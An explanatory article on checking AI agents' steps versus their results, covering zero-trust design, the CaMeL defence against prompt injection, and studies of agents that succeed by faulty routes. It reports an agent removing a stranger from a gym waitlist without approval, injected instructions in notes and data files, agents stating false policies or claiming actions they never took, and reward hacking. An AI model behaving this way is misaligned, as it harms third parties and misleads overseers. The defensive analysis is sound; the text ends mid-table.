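# Process verification and output checking in AI systems

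## What is the difference between checking an answer and checking the steps behind it?

Output checking and process verification are two ways to find out whether an AI system has done its work correctly. Output checking judges only the final result, such as the answer to a problem, a software patch or the state of a database after a task. Process verification judges the intermediate steps, either along with the result or instead of it. Developers apply both to language models that write out their reasoning and to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in a series of actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or issuing a refund.

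Checking an answer and checking the steps behind it can give different results for the same piece of work. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 by striking out the 6 above the line and the 6 below it, leaving 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, although 12/24 is 1/2. Leaving aside trivial cases such as 10/20, the method works for only four two-digit fractions smaller than one (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98). A teacher who reads the working will see the problem immediately, but one who marks only answers will pass the pupil on 16/64 and need another question to discover it.

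In August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported a case in which an AI agent took a bad step that harmed a stranger. A man named Andrew had asked the agent to book his gym classes. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and used Anthropic's Claude model. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent first found a flaw that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It reported that it had cancelled the first person's reservation as a test of the booking software, and that he was now third. Andrew told it to undo this, but it couldn't, because the software had let it remove another customer from the list but wouldn't let it add one.

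Andrew got a better place on the list, though not the one he wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, lists the episode as an example of the risks of agents, describing it as a task achieved in a way that the user had neither intended nor explicitly approved (ASD, 2026). News reports disagree about the order of events. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent removes the stranger in response to Andrew's request, while The Next Web, citing the ABC, reports that the first cancellation came before he asked. His place on the list is the same in both accounts, but the trajectory, the ordered record of an agent's actions and what it observed after each, would show which is correct.

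### Steps, verifiers and their mistakes

A step is the unit that a check examines, such as one line of an argument, one tool call or one subtask. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of a model's solution as a step and the final answer as the last step, so its process-based feedback also covers the result. Human annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that, even if true, someone would have to undo to reach the right solution.

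A verifier is the person, model, test, rule or proof checker that does the checking. A missed error is something wrong that it accepts, and a false alarm is something right that it rejects. The rate of one means little without the rate of the other. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in otherwise correct runs at a simulated customer-support desk and asked language models to find them. One model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 of the clean ones.

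Output checks can also reject correct answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". This was one of several defects that held Claude Opus 4.5 to 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. The score rose to 95% with the defects fixed and less restrictive software around the model.

The choice of output to check also matters. Anthropic defines the outcome of an agent's run as the final state of its environment, so a flight-booking agent succeeds if the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent claims in its closing message. Checking only that message is still output checking, but it is much less informative.

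### Four combinations of result and process

A result can be right or wrong, and the process behind it can be sound or faulty. The table shows what a verifier that makes no mistakes would do if it checked only the result or only the steps.

| Result | Process | Check of the result | Check of the steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Accepts | Accepts | Dividing both parts of 16/64 by 16 |
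| Right | Faulty | Accepts | Rejects | Striking out the 6s in 16/64 |
| Wrong | Sound | Rejects | Accepts | A refund that follows every rule and fails because the payment service is down |
| Wrong | Faulty | Rejects | Rejects | Striking out the 2s in 12/24 |

An agent can reach the right result through a wrong or forbidden step. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and found it common among agents. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, calls it a "false-pass" and gives an example from a bank. Two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised payment. One tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation of the complaint, and where to send it, as a US rule called Regulation E requires in such a case. The other leaves this out. The two dispute records are identical, so a check of the final state accepts both.

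Mohammadi's experiment shows that checking only an agent's reply can mislead when the fault is in the steps behind it. Four of the six types of planted fault left the reply unchanged. For example, an agent that refunds the correct amount without first confirming that the customer is eligible sends the same reply as one that did confirm it. A mid-sized model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

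The step-by-step judge did badly at catching another type of fault that sounds easier to spot, an invented promise added to the reply. It caught one of the four promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. Seeing every step did not ensure that it checked the final message.

In pure mathematics, valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false answer, but an agent can follow a sound process and still fail because it depends on services, records and people that may be unreliable. *ClawTrack* (2026), which scores agents' runs on four aspects of their process, found borderline runs that passed with unusually low process scores and others that failed despite scoring high on some aspects, while falling badly short on others. Process quality and task success had a correlation of 0.466, so they tend to go together, but too loosely for one to be used as a measure of the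 other. A low process score also does not always mean that a success was flawed. One of the "lucky passes" in *ClawTrack* had only taken long detours, which are wasteful but not necessarily wrong or forbidden.

### Four moments for a check

Checking can start during training, when the result of the check becomes feedback that changes the model. This is called outcome supervision if the feedback covers only the final result, and process supervision if it covers each step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple output check for mathematics problems in which the model puts its final answer in a box and a rule determines whether the answer is correct. Missing an error during training is especially harmful because training can reinforce whatever produced the error.

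After training, a system can write several candidate solutions and keep one. Uesato and colleagues had their models produce 96 per problem. One way to choose was a majority vote among the final answers, which ignores the reasoning. Another gave more weight to solutions that a trained verifier rated as probably correct. Best-of-N selection simply keeps the candidate that the verifier scores highest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare verifiers, including one that checked individual steps, and ranked each by how often its chosen solution had the right final answer.

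With agents, a check can also come before an action takes effect. In CXBench's default mode, the agent can only draft a dispute. A simulated customer confirms the details, and the surrounding software submits the draft only if it matches what the customer confirmed. ASD similarly recommends that, in everyday use, a person review and approve what the agent does. Someone who saw a request to cancel another customer's reservation could have refused it. Output checks can also happen at this stage if the product exists before anyone uses it. For example, a team can test a patch before installing it.

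An audit takes place after the run is over. CXBench checks for required notices at this stage, so nothing stops an agent from omitting one during the run, but a grader looks for the omission in the record afterwards. Anthropic's engineers read the records of test runs partly to check their own graders, since a run may fail because the agent made a mistake or because the grader rejected a valid solution. An audit can improve the next run, but it doesn't help the gym customer who has already lost first place in the queue.

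### How the distinction depends on scale

Whether something is a step or an output depends on the size of the task being considered. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, gives the example of a question-answering system in which one model turns the question into web searches, another picks relevant extracts from the results, and a third condenses a long answer into a short one. Each model's output can be judged separately, but it is also a step in answering the question. Ought expects most systems to fall between purely process-based and purely outcome-based. Its example is WebGPT, an early web-searching model that learned its search strategies from ratings of its final answers. This is outcome supervision, but it was used within a larger designed process.

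A written proof is an output, but judging it requires checking its steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a problem and a complete proof, lists the faults it finds and gives the proof a single score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it contains a fatal error or gap. Lightman and colleagues likewise say that when a solution has no easily checked final answer, deciding whether it is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake.

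The boundary also depends on what counts as the result. The stranger's missing reservation was part of the gym's waiting list, so an output check that compared the whole list before and after would have exposed the removal without examining any actions. The bank's missing notice left no trace in the dispute record. If the bank had made a logged notice part of the required end state, an output check would have caught the omission, and the process requirement would have become an output requirement.

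### The case for each kind of check

Checking an output takes little effort when a computer can recognise a right answer. A computer could do this for the mathematics problems that Lightman and colleagues used, but people had to label the steps, and they supplied about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of how developers train agents, names low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of rewarding outcomes, because a final answer usually has a clear standard to meet. DeepSeek tried rewarding steps while developing R1 and gave up early. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the history of that project, gives the reasons: in general reasoning it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate one is correct, and using a model to score steps encourages reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns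 to get high scores instead of solving the problem.

Checking only the output also leaves the agent free to choose its method. Anthropic's engineers found that tests requiring certain tool calls in a certain order were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers had not foreseen. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks. It still recommends checking whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely", so it opposes fixed scripts more than it opposes looking at steps. Freedom of method can help or harm. Anthropic reports with some approval that Opus 4.5, in a flight-booking test, found a loophole in the policy that served the user better than the expected solution, but the gym agent also served its user through a loophole.

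Users care first about results, such as whether a program they ordered works. Ought argues for supervising process, but it concedes that training a whole system on the final result can almost always do better on any single measure, and that such systems have displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

A wrong answer shows that there is a mistake somewhere, while checking the steps also shows where, as Lightman and colleagues point out. Checking steps can stop a harmful action before it happens, which matters most when the action can't be reversed. It also works when there is no result to judge. Shao and colleagues note that rewards for final answers don't apply to theorem proving, where the goal is the derivation itself. Ought gives the examples of forecasts over decades and policy questions, whose outcomes arrive too late or never. Similarly, engineers expected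 the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, even though they had not seen similar telescopes succeed. Ought also worries that a capable system trained on a measure of outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game that measure.

A step check needs a specification of what counts as correct or permitted, and often nobody has written one. *Beyond Task Completion* acknowledges that its checks of policy compliance cannot run in fields without formal procedures. The gym's booking software contained a partial specification. It checked whether users were entitled to make a given reservation or join a waiting list, but not whether a reservation they asked to cancel was their own.

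## What does zero trust require of an AI system?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which neither a request's origin nor the approval of an earlier request is a reason to trust it. The system checks each request before it takes effect, so zero trust is mainly a form of process verification. The gym's booking software lacked such a check on cancellations.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard account of zero trust. It contrasts zero trust with perimeter security, in which a firewall keeps outsiders out and anyone inside can access a broad range of systems. An attacker who gets past the firewall can then move from one system to the next. Under zero trust, an organisation assumes that an attacker is already inside and treats its own network as no safer than any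 other.

Airports have the same weakness. Passengers and staff pass through one security checkpoint and then mix around the boarding gates, where everyone is trusted. Rose and colleagues call this area an "implicit trust zone". The checkpoint can't enforce any rules past it, so they recommend making the zone as small as possible by moving checks closer to whatever needs protection. In a company, this could mean a check in front of each database as well as one at the edge of the network.

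Their seven tenets are an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication must be secure, including communication inside the organisation's own network.
3. Access to a resource lasts for one session, carries only the privileges that the task needs, and does not extend to other resources.
4. The decision to grant access depends on current circumstances, such as who is asking, the state of their device, the time and their recent behaviour.
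5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and applications, and trusts none of them by default.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing whether they may do what they ask) come before access, and can recur during a session.
7. The organisation collects information about its devices, network traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its rules.

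All seven concern access and the security of the systems involved, not the quality of the work someone does once they have access.

### One request from start to finish

A zero-trust system separates deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision. The policy decision point makes the decision, and the policy enforcement point opens or blocks the connection.

Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants to use the human resources database from a company laptop. Software on the laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the decision point. The decision point's policy engine checks the organisation's access rules, the employee's role, the condition of the laptop (such as whether it has the latest security patches), the database's requirements and reports of current threats. It then grants or refuses access and logs the decision.

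If the engine grants access, a second component, the policy administrator, sets up a connection between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database. The database communicates only with this gateway. The administrator closes the connection when the work is done, or earlier if the session times out, the employee fails to reauthenticate or a security alert arrives. The laptop software and the gateway together form the enforcement point.

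The engine can evaluate each request alone or in light of earlier ones. Suppose the employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the employee's role, so an engine that evaluates requests one at a time may allow them all, while one that keeps a history can raise an alert. An agent's steps can also be permitted individually but add up to a trajectory that nobody would have permitted.

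### Applying the principles to agents

Agents fit into this architecture fairly easily because it already covers access requests from software as well as people. In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends aligning agent security with zero-trust principles and NIST's guide, and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

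In the same month, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) proposed a framework for companies that deploy agents. It summarises zero trust as trusting nothing, verifying everything and assuming a breach has already happened. For agents, it adds cryptographic identities, permissions limited to each task, and protection for an agent's memory, where an attacker might plant false information.

If an agent has its own identity, its actions can be told apart from those of its user and other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent unique keys or certificates, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not on it. If several agents share a key, anyone who steals it can pose as any of them.

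An AI system should have the narrowest capability that still completes its task, which Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* calls "least agency". The joint guidance describes what can happen when an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

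The system also has to check authorisation at each tool call. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent sorts customer support requests and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, but the agent keeps relying on the stored approval and can still use sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance calls such an approval a stale "allow" decision, and recommends that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request.

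Even a fresh check can miss a problem if it examines only the calling agent. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers a user who delegates a task to agent A, which delegates part of it to B, which then delegates to C. If an attacker compromises A after the delegation, B and C still have valid credentials. *Agent-ZTA* therefore distinguishes the authority an agent received, D, from the authority it can use at time t, E(t). It requires E(t) ⊆ D, so an agent's usable authority can shrink when a security problem appears elsewhere in the chain but can never exceed the original grant. By default, the system refuses a request if the security information it needs about another agent is missing or out of date. The paper supports the design with worked examples but reports no measurements from a running system.

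Agents also have to treat the text they read as untrusted. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping an agent will follow them. Messages from other agents need similar caution, even when there is no attacker. The joint guidance describes a group of agents that plan, retrieve information and act. A small flaw makes them hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents fail and produce invented outputs, which others accept as true. Checking identities would not help, because the messages really do come from their apparent senders. Their content needs checking, and the guidance recommends confirming critical facts against several sources.

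Logs let people find out later what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want logs to cover tool calls, memory and decisions as well as inputs and outputs, and to be stored where agents can't alter them. They acknowledge that such logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to extract.

| Principle | Requirement for agents | Check on steps or outputs? |
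|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Each agent has its own keys and proves who it is when it makes a call | Steps |
| Least privilege | Permissions cover only the current task | Steps |
| Authorisation at the time of use | A policy decides on each tool call before it takes effect | Steps |
| No trust based on origin | Retrieved text and agents' messages need checking before use | Both, since one agent's output is a step in the larger task |
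| Monitoring | Logs record actions and decisions, and agents cannot alter them | Steps, usually afterwards |
| Validation of results | Independent sources confirm the critical parts of an output | Outputs |
| Assumed breach | Barriers between agents limit the damage that one can do | Neither, since this is containment |

### How CaMeL controls an agent

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies several of these principles to defend agents against prompt injection. It is based on the observation that an agent often needs to read untrusted text but rarely needs to follow instructions in it.

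In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Willison (2025) explains the design with an example from Google DeepMind's paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. An ordinary agent would read the notes before deciding what to do, so an instruction hidden in them could change its next action.

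CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document, and sends it. The planner has not read the notes, so nothing in them can add a step.

The interpreter, a separate piece of ordinary software, runs the program. The planner never receives the notes. When the interpreter needs information from them, it passes them to the second model, which has no tools and can only return a value such as an email address.

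Willison had proposed this division in 2023, but an attacker who can edit the notes might still get the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run as planned and send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter gives each value tags, known as capabilities, that record its sources and who may read it. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool's name, the values it would use and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. For example, a policy might allow the agent to email only trusted addresses. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

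In NIST's terms, CaMeL's policy is the decision point and its interpreter is the enforcement point. Besides checking each step, CaMeL fixes the sequence of steps before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

### What the tests found

Researchers have tested CaMeL mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat systems, with or without an attack. AgentDojo uses output checks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) explains that the benchmark inspects the state of the simulated system and reports how many tasks the agent completed and how many attacks succeeded.

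*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares CaMeL with its policies switched on and off. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the system ran on the MiMo-v2.5 model. With them on, every attack failed, but the system completed far fewer tasks. Dividing the work between two models was therefore not enough to stop these attacks, and most of the protection came from the policies.

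Two attacks of another type also succeeded with the policies off. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner's program, though fixed in advance, could carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful prompt injection attacks, although Schmidt Sciences, which supported the project, says that CaMeL blocked all known ones. Neither success was a clear failure of the design. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker controlled, a case that CaMeL's designers had excluded. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because it found the matching text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports the same problem with a different defence.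 The agent booked the hotel that the user wanted, but an output check raised a false alarm because the reviews the agent quoted mentioned the attacker's choice.

It is harder to establish how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* gives CaMeL's original result as 77% of tasks completed. In runs without attacks, Nikolaou and colleagues found that it completed 49 of 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports 29 of 97 for CaMeL and 59 for its own system, though none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. These evaluations used different set-ups, and *SecureClaw* connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, so the figures don't show how much task completion would fall for a particular user. They suggest that CaMeL's security is more consistent than its task completion.

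Some tasks were lost to false alarms. The test by Nikolaou and colleagues included no attacks, but both CaMeL and their extended version of it blocked the agent's plan in 17 of the 97 tasks. In ordinary use, some of these blocks might instead have been requests for the user's approval.

Other defences apply rules to tool calls and reduce the agent's usefulness less. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites results for one of these, Progent, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. During attacks, the agent completed 61.3% of tasks with Progent and 54.0% without it, presumably because fewer attacks diverted it.

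### Later work on CaMeL

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about order or unfinished duties. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates security alerts. The agent must confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it, and must eventually resolve or escalate any case it opens. A policy that checks only the current call cannot easily express the second rule, because the agent breaks it by never resolving or escalating the case.

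CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. It converts the planner's program into a map of all the paths the program could take. A model checker, which is a program that searches such maps for violations, then tests each rule. If a rule fails, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, which the planner can use to repair the plan. In a test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed the test around rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so it shows what the added check can catch, not how often agents produce such plans.

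Planning ahead also has limits. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce the trust rules in only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depended at least partly on facts that become available only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. Checks before and during a run therefore complement each other.

Fixing the plan in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to provide for whatever might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* instead lets the agent choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, while still tracking what the agent may do with data. Its system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack except the disputed hotel case.

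Companies might combine CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish an ordinary message from one that leaks confidential data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL can make this distinction because its checks consider where the data came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because the language's flexibility makes it difficult to prove in advance how information will flow.

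### Authorised does not mean correct

A customer-service agent can have its own identity, permission to issue refunds and a fresh approval for a particular refund, and still refund the wrong amount. A policy that limits refunds to the price of the order would catch some mistakes, but would still allow a full refund for a customer who had returned only one of two items. To catch that, someone would have to anticipate the case and write another rule, or compare the refund with the returned goods afterwards.

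In 22 of the 97 tasks tested by Nikolaou and colleagues, both systems permitted a plan that did not accomplish what the user had asked for. No attacker was involved. The researchers expect that a better planning model would help, but stricter security rules would not.

Overly broad permissions can also cause the gap. In an example from the joint guidance, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The deletion is authorised only because the organisation gave the agent far more access than it needed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

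Agents can misuse legitimate permissions, even narrow ones, and Anthropic warns that traditional access controls won't stop them. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem on shared supercomputers. In its scenario, an attacker hides instructions in a data file, and an agent with valid credentials follows them. The agent could then leak data through its encrypted connection to the company that runs its language model. The supercomputer's operators can't simply block this connection, because the agent needs it to work.

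Li and colleagues propose checking an agent's behaviour against limits based on its task, such as which files it may open, which network addresses it may contact and how much data it may send. Software on each machine records the agent's actions, and a central verifier can suspend or end the job. In their tests, the system detected all four types of attack. The limits alone achieved 75% detection, and detecting the rest required patterns from known attacks. But an agent could stay within every limit and still analyse the right files badly.

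Deriving rules from the user's request can bring a check closer to the user's purpose. Nikolaou and colleagues use a language model to propose requirements from the request, then use ordinary code to check them and turn them into formal rules. Their example is a request to look for suspicious transactions and change a password if there are any. A rule can ensure that the plan allows for a password change after the search, but it can't determine whether a transaction is suspicious.

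### The verifier also needs checking

Under zero trust, every connection depends on the policy engine and the policy administrator, so an error or break-in at either can undermine all the other checks. Rose and colleagues note that a staff member who can edit the engine's rules might make an unapproved change or a damaging mistake, and that a compromised policy administrator could grant access that the rules forbid. They recommend monitoring both components and logging and auditing every change to their configuration.

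Rose and colleagues also discuss AI systems that manage security on an organisation's behalf. Like any verifier, such a system can raise false alarms and miss real attacks. An attacker might also trick it into granting access they could not obtain directly. The risk increases if the system faces a weaker identity check than a human administrator, such as a single key instead of a password and a second proof of identity. In 2020 Rose and colleagues considered it an open question how these systems should authenticate themselves.

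A language model that screens for attacks is also vulnerable because it must read text that the attacker wrote. Willison argues that catching 99% of prompt injections is inadequate for security, since attackers will look for the remaining 1%. CaMeL has an advantage here because its policies are ordinary code and do not interpret the text as instructions. But it still relies on the interpreter, the people who write and maintain the policies, and the users who approve exceptions.

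Other designs also have to trust something. Khan and Syed assume that the decision and enforcement points are sound, and Li and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot take over the verifier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another, and cryptographic evidence that an agent is running unmodified code. This cryptographic evidence can show which program ran, but not whether its decisions were right.

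### The cost of verifying everything

Zero trust does not require applying every possible check to every action, which would be impractical. Rose and colleagues aim to reduce uncertainty, which they say "cannot be eliminated", and they want repeated checks to balance security with availability, usability and cost. They point out that an organisation could take a resource off the network and allow access only from a terminal connected to that resource. This would be safer, but in most cases so restrictive that people could not do their work. An organisation therefore has to decide which risks to reduce and which to accept.

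A zero trust architecture can be built from existing products. NIST and 24 partner organisations have built 19 example systems from commercially available technology. Not every check needs a person or a language model. CaMeLoT's model checker can reject a plan before the agent spends anything on carrying it out. Having a language model judge every step is a separate and potentially much larger expense.

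Human approval is harder to require for every action, and asking for it too often can make a system less safe. Willison warns that users who are asked constantly may begin to approve everything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed, and requiring human approval for those that could do serious harm. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

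Approvals can also be reused within limits. Rose and colleagues accept that a check made "sometime recently" may be enough for a particular transaction. The support agent in the joint guidance also relied on an earlier approval, but that approval was granted at start-up, covered sensitive account functions and stayed valid after an attacker had taken over one of the components. An agent could reuse a recent approval to read a public help page with little risk, but it needs a new one to change a customer's account.

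## How often do AI agents reach the right result by a wrong route?

In 2026, several research groups measured how often AI agents produce flawed successes, which are runs that reach the right result but include a wrong or forbidden step. They graded each run twice, once on its result and once on its procedure. Their figures range from about 5% to 92% of successful runs, mostly because they counted different things as faults. Models also reach correct mathematical answers through flawed reasoning, but an agent's wrong step can do harm even when the final result is right.

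### What the studies measured

*Beyond Task Completion* used tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent must follow a written policy and can use tools to look up and change records. The benchmark grades the result, mainly by checking whether the final records are correct. Three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) attempted each task four times.

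GPT-5 then judged the transcripts. It applied four consistency checks, each of which compares one part of the record with another:

- **Policy compliance** compares the agent's actions with the rules. An agent fails if it cancels a ticket for a reason the policy doesn't allow.
- **Policy faithfulness** compares what the agent says about the rules with the rules themselves. Kimi told one customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that did not exist.
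- **Execution consistency** compares what the agent says it is doing with what it does. In several runs the customer agreed to a transfer to a human colleague, and the agent never made it.
- **Data faithfulness** compares the details the agent gives with what its tools returned. Mistral quoted a total of $282 when the tool data implied $542.

Two more checks tested whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. A success counted as clean only if it passed all six.

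By this standard, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were flawed, compared with 76% of Mistral's in the shop and 78% at the airline. Checking the procedure also changed how the models ranked. Mistral completed more of the shop tasks than Kimi (68% against 61%), but only 16% of its runs succeeded without flaws, compared with 27% of Kimi's.

A company that deploys an agent needs it to work every time, so *Beyond Task Completion* also counted the tasks that a model passed in all four trials. GPT-5 passed 58% of the shop tasks this way when judged by results alone, but only 24% when every trial also had to be clean. Kimi fell from 31% to 4% and Mistral from 46% to 3%. On the airline tasks, no model had four clean successes on more than 18% of tasks. This measure is harsh because one fault in any trial disqualifies the task.

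*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) grades an agent's procedure with ordinary software instead of a model. It simulates 47 real cases from patient advocacy, the work of helping people obtain care that a clinician has recommended. The agent might have to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. Each time the agent acts, the software checks whether it has the necessary permission, whether it has confirmed the facts it relies on, and whether the case prohibits the action.

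Fourteen models each attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Of these, 921 reached every required outcome, but 254 of the 921 (28%) broke at least one rule along the way. The agent lacked a permission in 164 runs, lacked evidence in 126, and did something the case prohibited in 88. Some runs fell into more than one group.

The share of flawed successes rose with difficulty, from 11% in the light cases to 24% in the standard ones and 45% in the hard ones. Difficulty depends on how a case is built, such as how many permissions the agent has to obtain, not on how well models did. Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, more than any other model, but it broke a rule in 36% of those successes. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 53.9% of its runs and broke a rule in 14% of its successes.

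The highest rate comes from *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026). Vo and colleagues tested two skills, which are sets of written instructions for recurring jobs. One divides a company's revenue among nine software applications according to how much computing each one uses. The other also calculates each application's revenue relative to its cost. They ran 240 trials with three models, two agent frameworks and two versions of the instructions.

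In 164 trials, the agent passed all seven checks of the final state, which covered the stored figures and the structure of the response. In 151 of those trials (92%), it failed at least one check on its steps, such as whether it had read the saved data back from the database before calculating. These were all 109 successful runs of the first skill and 42 of the 55 successful runs of the second.

### Why the rates differ so much

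More checks give an agent more chances to fail one. Vo and colleagues applied 104 checks to each run of the first skill and 80 to each run of the second, and they counted a success as flawed if it failed even one step check. On average, the agents passed between 82% and almost 100% of the checks, depending on the set-up, so the 92% figure is compatible with agents that did most of the job as instructed.

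Some of these checks also required one particular answer where the instructions had left the question open. For example, when a server's memory could not sensibly be divided among applications, the tool could return the whole server's memory, but the check required zero. Vo and colleagues accept that a flagged run is not necessarily defective, and they did not rate the severity of the faults. They did test one likely source of false alarms, a rule against irrelevant tools that had caught some routine housekeeping. Removing the rule left the count at 151, because every flagged run had also failed another check.

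One minor rule can account for most of the violations in a study. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check runs against them. They applied it to runs on tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, got full marks for the result in 58 runs but broke at least one rule in 48 of them (83%).

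However, 449 of the 723 violations counted for this model, across successful and failed runs, were cases of the agent messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time. The instructions forbid this, but it doesn't necessarily affect the outcome, and few customers would notice. GPT-4.1 did it 29 times and o4-mini never did. Sharma and colleagues also warn that AgentPex can penalise one mistake twice when the rules it extracts overlap.

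At the other extreme, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used a fixed set of rules to check only the actions that change records. On tau²-bench's airline tasks, 10 of 189 successful runs (5%) broke a rule, as did 17 of 98 (17%) in another set of runs. These rates are low partly because a forbidden change often leaves the records in the wrong state, so the run fails the result check and isn't counted as successful.

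Yu's rules also don't cover what the agent tells the customer, and *Beyond Task Completion* found many faults there. Depending on the model, only 24% to 35% of the faults in its successful airline runs were actions or decisions that broke policy. Most of the rest were false or unsupported statements about the policy or the customer's data.

| Study | Tasks | Flawed share of successes | Faults counted | Verifier |
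|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | Airline service | 5% and 17% | Forbidden changes to records | Fixed rules |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Patient advocacy | 28% | Missing permission or evidence, prohibited actions | Fixed rules |
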